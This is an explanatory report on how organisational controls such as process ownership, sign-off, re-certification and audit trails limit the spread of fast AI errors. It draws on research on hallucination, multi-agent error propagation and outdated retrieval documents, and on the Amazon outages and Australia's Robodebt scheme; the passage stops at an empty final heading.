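# Process ownership, sign-off, re-certification and audit trails as controls on fast AI errors

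## The controls and where they come from

Process ownership, sign-off, re-certification and audit trails are organisational controls, which use people, authority and records to prevent errors or reveal them. Accountants, bank supervisors and computer security staff developed them for people and conventional software. Organisations now apply them to AI systems, which can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Process ownership gives a named person the authority to stop the system. Sign-off requires a person to approve an output before it is used, or to approve the limits within which the system works alone. Re-certification requires people to review earlier approvals at set times, and an audit trail lets them work out later what went wrong and whom it affected.

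### The terms, applied to supplier invoices

Most companies pay their suppliers in much the same way. A clerk enters the invoice into the accounts system and compares it with the order and the delivery note, a manager approves it, and the company pays it in the next payment run. This is a *process*, a repeated series of steps that turns an input (a request for money) into a result (a correct payment). The company's *operating model* is the wider arrangement of roles, decision rights, procedures and records by which it runs its work. It determines who may spend how much, who may change a supplier's bank details and where a disputed invoice goes.

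The *process owner* is the one named person who answers for the results of a process and has the authority to change or stop it. For invoices, this is often the head of accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers. A manager who answers for duplicate payments but cannot halt a payment run is not the process owner, and neither is an IT administrator who can halt the run but answers only for the software.

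Everyday English uses "accountable" and "responsible" almost interchangeably, and organisations keep them apart. The *accountable* person answers for the result; the *responsible* people do the work. A RACI table sets this out step by step, and adds the people to ask beforehand (consulted) and the people to tell (informed). For invoices it might look like this:

| Step | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
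| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Head of procurement | Supplier records clerk | Department that wants the supplier | Accounts payable |
| Match the invoice to the order and delivery note | Head of accounts payable | Accounts payable clerk | Warehouse | Buyer who placed the order |
| Approve an invoice above £10,000 | Head of the department that ordered | Budget manager | Buyer who placed the order | Accounts payable |
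| Release the weekly payment run | Head of accounts payable | Payments officer | Cash manager | Finance director |

Each row has only one accountable person, because two people who share a duty can each assume the other has done it. The head of accounts payable, as process owner, is also accountable for anything the rows don't cover, such as a change of bank details that procurement makes after the invoice has been checked. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), fills in the same four columns for AI services. If an AI system takes over invoice matching, the people who run the system replace the clerk under "responsible", but the person under "accountable" stays the same.

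*Sign-off* is a recorded approval by a named person, required before an output, a change or a system may proceed. The department head's approval of a £12,000 invoice is a sign-off on an individual output. If the company lets software pay small invoices by itself, somebody has to approve the *operating limits*, which are the permissions, volumes, values and conditions within which a system may act without approval of each action. Such limits might let the software pay any invoice under £500 that matches its order, up to £50,000 a day. Unlike the department head, the person who approves the limits sees none of the invoices and is judging how bad a day's payments could get.

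*Re-certification* is a repeated, recorded decision on whether a system, its data, its permissions and its owner are still fit for the approved use. For example, every six months the head of accounts payable might review the list of people and programs that can release money, remove anyone who has changed jobs, and decide whether to keep the £500 limit. Unlike ordinary monitoring, which produces readings, re-certification requires a decision, and the person making it must be able to refuse approval.

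An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what was done, with which inputs, by which software version and on whose authority. For one payment, it would hold the invoice as received, the order it matched, the version of the matching software, the approver's name and the time of approval. An auditor cannot rely on a log that only the engineers who built the system can interpret.

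### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Auditors sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect. For example, the accounts system blocks payment of an invoice that has no matching order, or prevents the same person from both creating a supplier and paying it. A detective control finds errors that have already happened, as when a clerk compares the company's ledger with a supplier's monthly statement and notices a double payment. A corrective control repairs the damage, for instance by recovering the money, correcting the faulty supplier record and paying anyone who was underpaid.

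Preventive controls take time on every transaction, including the great majority that are correct. Detective controls take less work per item but let an error continue until someone finds it. *Exposure*, the number of wrong outputs released before the error is stopped, depends heavily on that delay. Suppose software that handles 400 invoices a day starts to apply the wrong tax code to all of them. By the time of a monthly reconciliation, after about 20 working days, 8,000 invoices may be wrong. A daily check limits exposure to about 400, provided the person checking knows the right code. An approver who looked at every invoice before payment could in principle reduce exposure to zero, but one who thought the wrong code was correct would approve all 8,000.

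Sign-off is a preventive control. Re-certification mostly detects errors, because it reviews a past period, though withdrawing permission prevents further errors. An audit trail prevents very little by itself, apart from deterring people who know it exists, and it detects nothing unless somebody reads it. It is most useful for correction, when the company has to find the 8,000 invoices among all the others. Correction also needs a process owner with the power to halt the payment run and order the repair, because without one the error can continue even if the logs are excellent.

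### The three lines model

Large organisations usually use the three lines model to decide who checks a process owner. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, promotes the model, and Mims (2026) summarises the current version in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Management and operational staff form the first line, which owns the risk and runs the controls. Specialist risk functions form the second line and provide expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance, reports functionally to the board, and takes no management decisions.

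For invoices, accounts payable is the first line. A financial control or information security team in the second line might write the rule that nobody may both create and pay a supplier, and sample the records for breaches. Internal audit would then test whether the rule works and whether the second line's sampling would catch a breach. For an AI system, the second line is often a model risk or AI governance team. Such a team can easily end up approving the first line's outputs one by one, and the people who run the process may then stop regarding the results as theirs.

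Firms used the three lines model before standard-setters adopted it. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an essay from a seller of risk management software, traces the name to a 2003 paper in which the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, observed that many firms already had "three lines of defence". The IIA published its own version in 2013, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, adopted the term in 2015. In 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defence" because, according to its *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

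The newest version dates from 8 July 2026. According to The IIA's *Statements of Position*, it mainly addresses boards and requires safeguards wherever the head of internal audit also takes on second-line work. Protecht finds little material change from 2020 and says safeguards do not resolve every practical concern about auditors reviewing their own work. The same concern applies to AI, because internal auditors who helped design an AI system's approval process are poorly placed to report later that the process does not work.

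### Where each control became routine

US law had required listed companies to keep internal accounting controls since 1977. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, required executives to sign off on those controls. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify each quarterly and annual report. Under section 404, management assesses the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. To assess a control, a company first had to write the process down, name someone responsible for each control and keep evidence that the control had operated, so process ownership, sign-off and documentary evidence became annual routines.

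Reviews of user access developed alongside the other controls. The reliability of a finance system's figures depends on who can alter them, and staff who change jobs tend to keep their old permissions. Auditors therefore asked companies to show that managers periodically reviewed the list of people with access and removed permissions that were no longer needed, which is the simplest form of re-certification.

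Banks began applying periodic review to models as well as people after US regulators issued guidance in 2011 on model validation and review. The practice of approving limits instead of individual actions came from electronic trading, where orders leave in milliseconds and no person can approve each one. The US market access rule of 2010 required brokers to set automatic limits on orders before they reached an exchange.

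People in all of these fields expected approvals to go stale, because staff leave or change roles and markets drift away from the data behind a bank's model. They could also mostly assume that whatever they had approved would stay the same until someone in the organisation, or someone the organisation could ask, changed it, and that it would treat the same case the same way each time.

### What AI changes

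That assumption of repeatability is the first to weaken. Language models usually produce text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an essay from the London School of Innovation, adds that model updates, context and small differences in data can also make two practically identical cases come out differently. The essay offers illustrations but no measurements. Testing can easily miss an error that appears only in some runs. If a system gets a particular invoice wrong in 2% of runs, a single test of that invoice has a 2% chance of showing the fault, and even 50 independent runs have only about a 64% chance. The audit trail also has to store the model's output, because an auditor can't count on reproducing it by running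 the model again on the same inputs, as they often can with a conventional program.

A language model's errors are also hard to spot, because it can state a payment term that appears nowhere in the contract as fluently as a real one. A clerk's mistake often leaves a visible sign, such as an empty field or a total that does not add up, and conventional software frequently fails with an error message. An approver who only reads the model's output has very little evidence of an error and has to open the contract, which takes most of the time the system was supposed to save.

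Many organisations rent access to an AI model hosted by a supplier. The supplier can replace or adjust the model without the customer doing anything, so the customer's records will show no change to approve. A sign-off from last month may then cover a system that is no longer in use, and a review due in five months comes too late to help. CDDO therefore counts a supplier's change of model as an update and bans "silent updates".

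An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. An assistant that suggests a tax code leaves the clerk time to disagree. An agent with the right permissions could read the supplier's email, change the bank details and release the payment, so its permissions matter more than the wording of anything it writes. Advice can also move closer to action without an agent. LSI describes recruiters who use a model to rank candidates "for convenience" and gradually stop challenging the order. The hiring manager still formally signs off every shortlist, but the model's suggestion has become policy without anyone deciding that it should.

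### The EU AI Act's dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns versions of these controls into legal duties. It sorts AI uses into *risk tiers* by possible harm and requires stricter controls for higher tiers. Duties for the "high-risk" tier include record-keeping (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), quality management (Article 17) and obligations on the organisations that use the systems (Article 26). These were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

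The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved both dates. Annex III uses now come under the high-risk rules on 2 December 2027, and Annex I products follow on 2 August 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December 2026, gives the same dates. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities and assessment arrangements being set up late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

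The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. A hiring tool that enters service before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after that date, so a large enough update from the supplier could make it subject to them. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Software that pays supplier invoices would ordinarily fall under neither annex, and the Act leaves the choice of controls for that work largely to the company.

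## How one wrong answer becomes thousands

In the tax-code example every invoice was wrong, so exposure was simply the daily volume times the number of days. Most faulty systems get only some of their outputs wrong, and the general formula has a term for that:

exposure = outputs per hour × share wrong × hours until stopped

A clerk who processes 10 invoices an hour and gets 2% of them wrong makes 1.6 errors on average in an eight-hour day. A system that processes 5,000 an hour and gets 1% wrong makes 400 in the same day. Its error rate is half the clerk's, but it works 500 times as fast, so it makes 250 times as many errors. Someone would have to stop it within two minutes to keep its errors down to the clerk's 1.6.

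The same figures also support automation. The system handled 40,000 invoices that day. The 500 clerks needed for that volume would have made 800 errors, so a company that replaced them with the system would halve its errors to 400. Whether it would be better off depends on how those 400 errors are related and how long they go unnoticed.

"Hours until stopped" includes the time taken to notice the error and then to act on it. A delay of only minutes in acting can be ruinous, as it was for the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. The formula also weights every error equally, although a wrong bank account usually costs more than a wrong department code.

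### Scattered and common-cause errors

*Common-cause errors* all come from one source, such as a faulty instruction, an outdated wiki page (as at Amazon) or the income-averaging rule behind Australia's Robodebt welfare debts. Scattered errors arise separately, for example from a smudged scan on one invoice and an odd abbreviation on another.

An average accuracy figure doesn't show whether errors are scattered or share a cause. Suppose the system is 99% accurate on its 40,000 invoices. The 400 errors might be spread over thousands of suppliers, or they might be all the invoices from one country that changed its tax rate last month. A supplier with 100 invoices would expect one to be wrong if the errors were scattered, but would find all 100 wrong if it were in that country. A breakdown by country would reveal the problem immediately.

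Averages over time are misleading in the same way. If a faulty instruction is active on one day in 100 and makes every output that day wrong, long-run accuracy is still 99% and average exposure is still 400 errors a day. Scattered errors would number between 340 and 460 on almost every day. The faulty instruction instead causes 40,000 errors on one day and none on the other 99, so a test on any of those 99 days would give a perfect score.

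Second opinions also help much less when the checkers' errors have the same cause. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, a majority will miss only 2.8%. If all three miss the same 10% because they consult the same outdated tax table, the majority will still miss 10%.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of planting a factual error in the input shared by a group of AI agents with the effect of planting it in one agent's input. The groups answered questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The tests covered three Qwen language models and six ways of organising the group. The shared error cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4. Even the largest model, which was the most accurate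 without planted errors, lost 21 to 33 points to the shared error. Some of the gap arises because a shared error reaches more agents, but an error in a company's shared document would spread in the same way. The groups were also weak before any errors were planted (one started at 38% accuracy), so the size of these effects may not carry over to better systems.

### Why confident errors last longer

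Few organisations check every output. Staff review the ones that seem doubtful, or the software sends a case to a person only when the model marks it as uncertain. A wrong answer worded as confidently as a right one gets past both checks, and the company may first hear of it from a supplier. For the system that makes 50 errors an hour, exposure is about 50 errors if an early one carries a warning and a clerk recognises the fault within the hour, but 2,000 if none carries a warning and the first complaint arrives after five working days.

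How often this happens depends partly on *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models produce confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Three of its four authors work at OpenAI.

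The explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. A model can learn what a birthday statement looks like without learning the date, and it will then produce a plausible date. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This result assumes that the text contains no errors, but real training text contains many.

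Calibration doesn't prevent such falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which predicts text well must produce some falsehoods, and that later training reduces them but makes the model less calibrated. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 fit that argument, since the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable, because a program could answer from a fixed database and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

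Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, uses birthdays as an example: a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and abstaining has none, so over thousands of questions the guessing model looks better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and an abstention scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A company that buys a model on accuracy alone will also tend to choose one that guesses.

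### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does penalise guessing. The test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that guesses instead of abstaining therefore has a rate near 100%, however many questions it answers correctly.

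In the first results, which Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, published in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at 28%. In the 1 November 2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The company changed the questions in between, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but the best models now abstain far more reliably than their predecessors did.

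Other leading models still guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November 2026, at 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46. It therefore answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 right and 5 wrong. At 5,000 such questions an hour, Claude Fable 5.1 would produce about 1,100 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Carbon about 230, even though Claude Fable 5.1 gets more right. Routine office questions are probably easier, because Artificial Analysis removed from its test the questions that most models could already answer reliably.

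A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can reach one by declining nearly every question. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%.

Even a well-calibrated model gives little protection against bad data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from guessing. A model working from last year's tax table will give last year's rate with high confidence, because that rate matches the table.

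### An error in a chain of agents

Suppose four agents share the work on supplier invoices. The first misreads payment terms of "30 days" as "3 days". The second uses that to calculate the due date, the third schedules an urgent payment, and the fourth tells the cash manager that this supplier requires fast payment. Only the first agent made a mistake. The fourth agent's message agrees with the payment schedule, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

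If each of five agents in a chain is right 99% of the time and none corrects another, the chain is wrong 4.9% of the time, compared with 1% for a single agent. Exposure over the eight-hour day rises from 400 to 1,960. Real agents sometimes catch each other's errors, which may be one reason an error planted in a single agent did so little harm in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on the subject. The revised version compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, office tasks and software repair. It tested 260 combinations in all, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same computing budget for teams and single agents. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing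 them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that reviewed the agents' work. Decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | none |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
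| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 amplification factor as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents generate along the way. It can't mean that a team gave 17 times as many wrong answers as the single agent, which already failed on 53% of tasks. They put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658).

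A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) supports the cautious reading. If several agents handle separate subtasks and one surviving error spoils the result, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent. The teams in the main experiments had no more than four agents. No independent researchers appear to have repeated the experiment. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, finds that the results fit its own model of shared failures, but its only new test uses synthetic data.

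Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in the three kinds of team where members checked each other's work or a coordinator checked it. They fell by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the checkers could compare numbers. Among independent agents, errors rose by 4.6%. Checking also used up budget. A coordinator raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, but lowered it from 57% to 28% in a planning game whose steps had to be done in order.

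A coordinator can spread errors too. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in a group of agents and counted how many came to state it or rely on it. In the model they fitted to the results, the claim eventually reached every agent when all messages passed through a hub, and 92% of agents when they were arranged in a chain. With a hub, an agent that read a message containing the claim had a 67% chance of adopting it in each round, and so a 96% chance of adopting it within three rounds. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings if a coordinator helps when it checks claims against other evidence and does harm when it repeats a false claim to every agent.

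Better models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of larger models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. If that holds generally, agreement among several copies of a strong model is weak evidence that they are right.

### When outputs return as data

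An error can persist after the model that made it is fixed. Suppose a model summarises a call with a supplier and writes "payment terms: 14 days" into the supplier's record, when the contract allows 30. An engineer fixes the model the next day, but nobody corrects the record, which carries no sign that a model wrote it. The payment software keeps paying that supplier 16 days early. Six months later, an agent verifying the terms checks the payment history and finds dozens of payments at 14 days, which look like independent confirmation but all come from the one bad summary.

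For such an error, the hours in the exposure formula run until someone corrects the record and everything derived from it. Xie and colleagues observed the same mechanism on a smaller scale. Agents reused each other's messages until they treated a false claim as agreed fact. Once an agent had adopted the claim, it almost never dropped it (the fitted rate was at most 2.5% per round). Rewording at each step also made the claim hard to trace to its origin. These agents exchanged messages within a single task, whereas a company database keeps records for years, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't provide a rate for business records.

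The error can also feed back through training. Kalai and colleagues list errors in training text among the causes of hallucination, because models reproduce them. A company that trains a model on its own past records would teach it the 14-day terms.

### The case for central systems

A shared system can also be corrected in one place. One corrected instruction changes every later output of a central system, whereas a company correcting a misunderstanding among 500 clerks has to find out who has it, retrain them and hope that the old habit doesn't return. Yu and colleagues tested such a repair in their six arrangements. Disabling agents' functions left accuracy at about 17%, and restoring the instructions of one well-chosen agent brought it back to 31%, against 32% for the intact groups. However, the researchers knew that a repair existed, while an operations team facing an unexplained error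 doesn't know whether one does.

The repair also does not correct earlier outputs, and it reaches every copy only if the company knows where the copies are. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The specialists described companies with thousands of agents and no clear record of who owned them, and they feared chain reactions that no one had the authority to stop. The study does not measure how often such failures occur.

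Human errors can do more harm than comparisons with machines often imply. In TechTarget's *The trust-at-speed paradox*, the analyst Stephen Catanzano writes that a human analyst's mistake is "usually contained", but he gives no evidence. A clerk who has misunderstood a tax rule will apply it wrongly every time it comes up. If that clerk processes 10 invoices an hour and gets 2% wrong, they make 400 errors in a working year of 2,000 hours, as many as the system makes in a day. A quarterly review would stop the clerk after about 100 errors and the system after about 25,000.

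## Unverified data behind confident answers

A language model can work as designed and still give thousands of wrong answers if the documents it reads are out of date. Companies commonly use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) to answer questions about their own rules. For each question, software searches the company's documents and gives the model what it finds. This makes the model less likely to guess, but its answers depend on documents that people may have written years earlier for other readers.

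### From an old page to a confident answer

Suppose a company extends its deadline for disputing a supplier's invoice from 30 days to 60. Procurement publishes a new page on the internal wiki, but the old page stays up because its author has left and nobody else maintains it. A clerk then asks the company's AI assistant how long she has to dispute an invoice.

The software has already split every document into short passages and converted each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The software converts the clerk's question in the same way and picks the few passages whose numbers are closest. This step does not check whether a passage still applies. The two wiki pages cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so their numbers are almost equally close to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented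 Generation* (2026) makes this point using the same change from 30 to 60 days. *Contradictions in Context* (2025), which tested medical questions against research abstracts from different years, also concluded that similarity alone is not enough for reliable answers.

Next, the software pastes the chosen passages into the model's prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The prompt may not include a passage's date, owner or approval status, and the wiki may not record them for a neglected page. If the search found only the old page, the model writes that the deadline is 30 days. If it found both, the model may choose either figure or mix them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a question about vitamin D that brings up a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. A conventional system puts both into the prompt and may give an inconsistent answer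 without mentioning the conflict. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding that 57% of queries on the web retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other.

The clerk sees one fluent sentence, perhaps with a link. The link works and the old page does give 30 days, so checking the source would only confirm the error. An automatic test that compares the answer with the retrieved passage would also pass it. As with last year's tax table, the model's confidence doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. The clerk could find the mistake only if she already knew about the newer page.

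### Experiments with outdated documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often one outdated document turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 cases in which an official source had reversed itself: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. They asked a model each question without any document and kept the questions it answered correctly. Then they added one outdated document to the prompt and asked again.

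In the mildest version, the document showed its year and the prompt did not tell the model to trust it. On medical questions, the document still overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B, two small models that anyone can download. Adding an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%.

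Ahmed and colleagues also tested larger versions of both models in all four fields. The table shows the share of correct answers that one outdated document overturned when the prompt contained that instruction and called the document "most current".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
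| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Even OpenAI's much newer and stronger GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. When the researchers instead gave six Qwen and Llama models the up-to-date medical document, no correct answer became wrong, and the document corrected at least 97% of the wrong ones. The models followed whatever document they received, which is what a company wants from a retrieval system as long as its documents are right.

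A working system would probably have a lower error rate than the table suggests, because a real search often finds newer pages alongside the old one. But the test was easier than office work in one way, because its models already had the right answer. No model learns a company's dispute deadline from public text, so an assistant that reads only the old page has nothing to check it against. Companies also have good reason to use the instruction that did so much harm, because without it the assistant might answer from general knowledge instead of company policy.

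Putting a date on every document achieved little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and showed the models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and obsolete the second. Qwen2.5 72B changed its answer as it should in 6 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The small models improved much less. An expiry date such as "valid until 30 June 2024" therefore helps a capable model much more than a date of writing such as "written in 2019", but somebody has to know the expiry date and record it.

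Asking models to spot outdated documents did not work well either. A Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen mostly called the outdated ones uncertain. Models sometimes followed a document that they had identified as doubtful in another trial.

Methods designed to handle conflicts between a document and a model's own knowledge can increase errors. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested AdaCAD, which gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. On questions the model could answer unaided, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents, compared with 20% when the model simply read them. The paper proposes that the model state both sources' answers before committing to one, so the clerk at least knows that a second figure exists.

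### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website suffered several outages in early March 2026. Amazon says that one of them involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that it has since updated its internal guidance. In its statement, Amazon does not specify which outage this was, what the advice was, or the age or owner of the wiki page.

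Most other details come from press accounts of internal documents. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*, which relies largely on Business Insider and the Financial Times, describes two large failures. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon recorded about 1.6 million website errors and 120,000 lost orders. An internal review reportedly named the company's AI assistant, Q, as a primary contributor. On 5 March, US orders fell by 99% and the company lost 6.3 million orders. NDTV reports that this outage followed a production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. The Indian Express dates the six-hour outage to 2 March, but Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, dates it to 5 March.

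If these accounts are right, the outage involving the wiki advice was probably the one on 2 March. That outage lost about 2% as many orders as the one that reportedly began with an unapproved change.

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a 10 March meeting where managers reviewed the incidents. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It calls the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI" because its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

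Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. In Amazon's account, a page was out of date, a tool gave advice based on it, an engineer followed the advice, and the systems failed to contain the result. Amazon calls only the last two the cause. A company trying to prevent a repeat could intervene at any of these four points.

Amazon's reported response focused on changes to code. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, reportedly told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the business. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. Engineers reportedly had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated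 checks against central reliability rules. The Indian Express reports that Amazon also told the owners of these systems, and the directors and vice presidents above them, to audit all changes to live code in their organisations.

Tom's Hardware went further in its early coverage, reporting that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. Both the denial and the reports of the 90-day reset could be accurate if the extra reviews apply to every change to a critical system, whether or not anyone used AI. Amazon's statement does not mention the reset.

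Two reviewers would have caught the stale advice only if one of them knew the page was wrong. Of the measures Amazon or the press has described, only the updated guidance deals with the page itself.

### Robodebt and the assumption of even earnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one unverified assumption for more than four years. It used fixed rules and no machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated it called the automation "a system of business rules", in a passage quoted by iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and noted that the rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

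The scheme compared the income people on benefits had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on each fortnight's earnings, but an employer's figure often covered a much longer period. As barnoldlaw (2023) explains, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights. Wherever the average exceeded the amount a person could earn before the benefit fell, the system treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt.

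Suppose a benefit lets people earn $300 a fortnight and then falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then claims the benefit for the next 13 while earning nothing. If her employer reports the $13,000 against the whole year, the average is $500 a fortnight. The system calculates that she was $200 over the threshold in each fortnight on the benefit and bills her $100 for each, or $1,300 in total, although she owes nothing.

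The tax record in this example is correct, and so is everything the student reported. The false debt comes from the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Australian policy had long encouraged irregular earnings. Parliament had amended the benefit laws more than 20 times since 1980 to promote part-time and casual work, according to The Conversation. Averaging also reduced human investigation. An officer who asked for payslips could have seen the six-month gap. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm".

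Mortgage Business's coverage of the Commission's report puts the unlawful debts at 1.73 billion Australian dollars, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a Royal Commission, had earlier estimated the same total for about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, and estimated that the authorities pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The government that set up the Commission counts more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Services Australia, the agency responsible, says it calculated "some debts" from averaged income, so averaging did not produce every debt. According to an overview by Australia's bank and insurance regulator, APRA (2024), the Commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke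 the income rules in the Social Security Act.

The summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet averaging continued until November 2019. About two-thirds of the scheme's life came after that criticism. Better data checks could have exposed the false assumption earlier, but they could not have made ministers act on it. Commissioner Holmes wrote that preventing a repeat "will depend on the will of the government of the day", in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

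### Controls on the data

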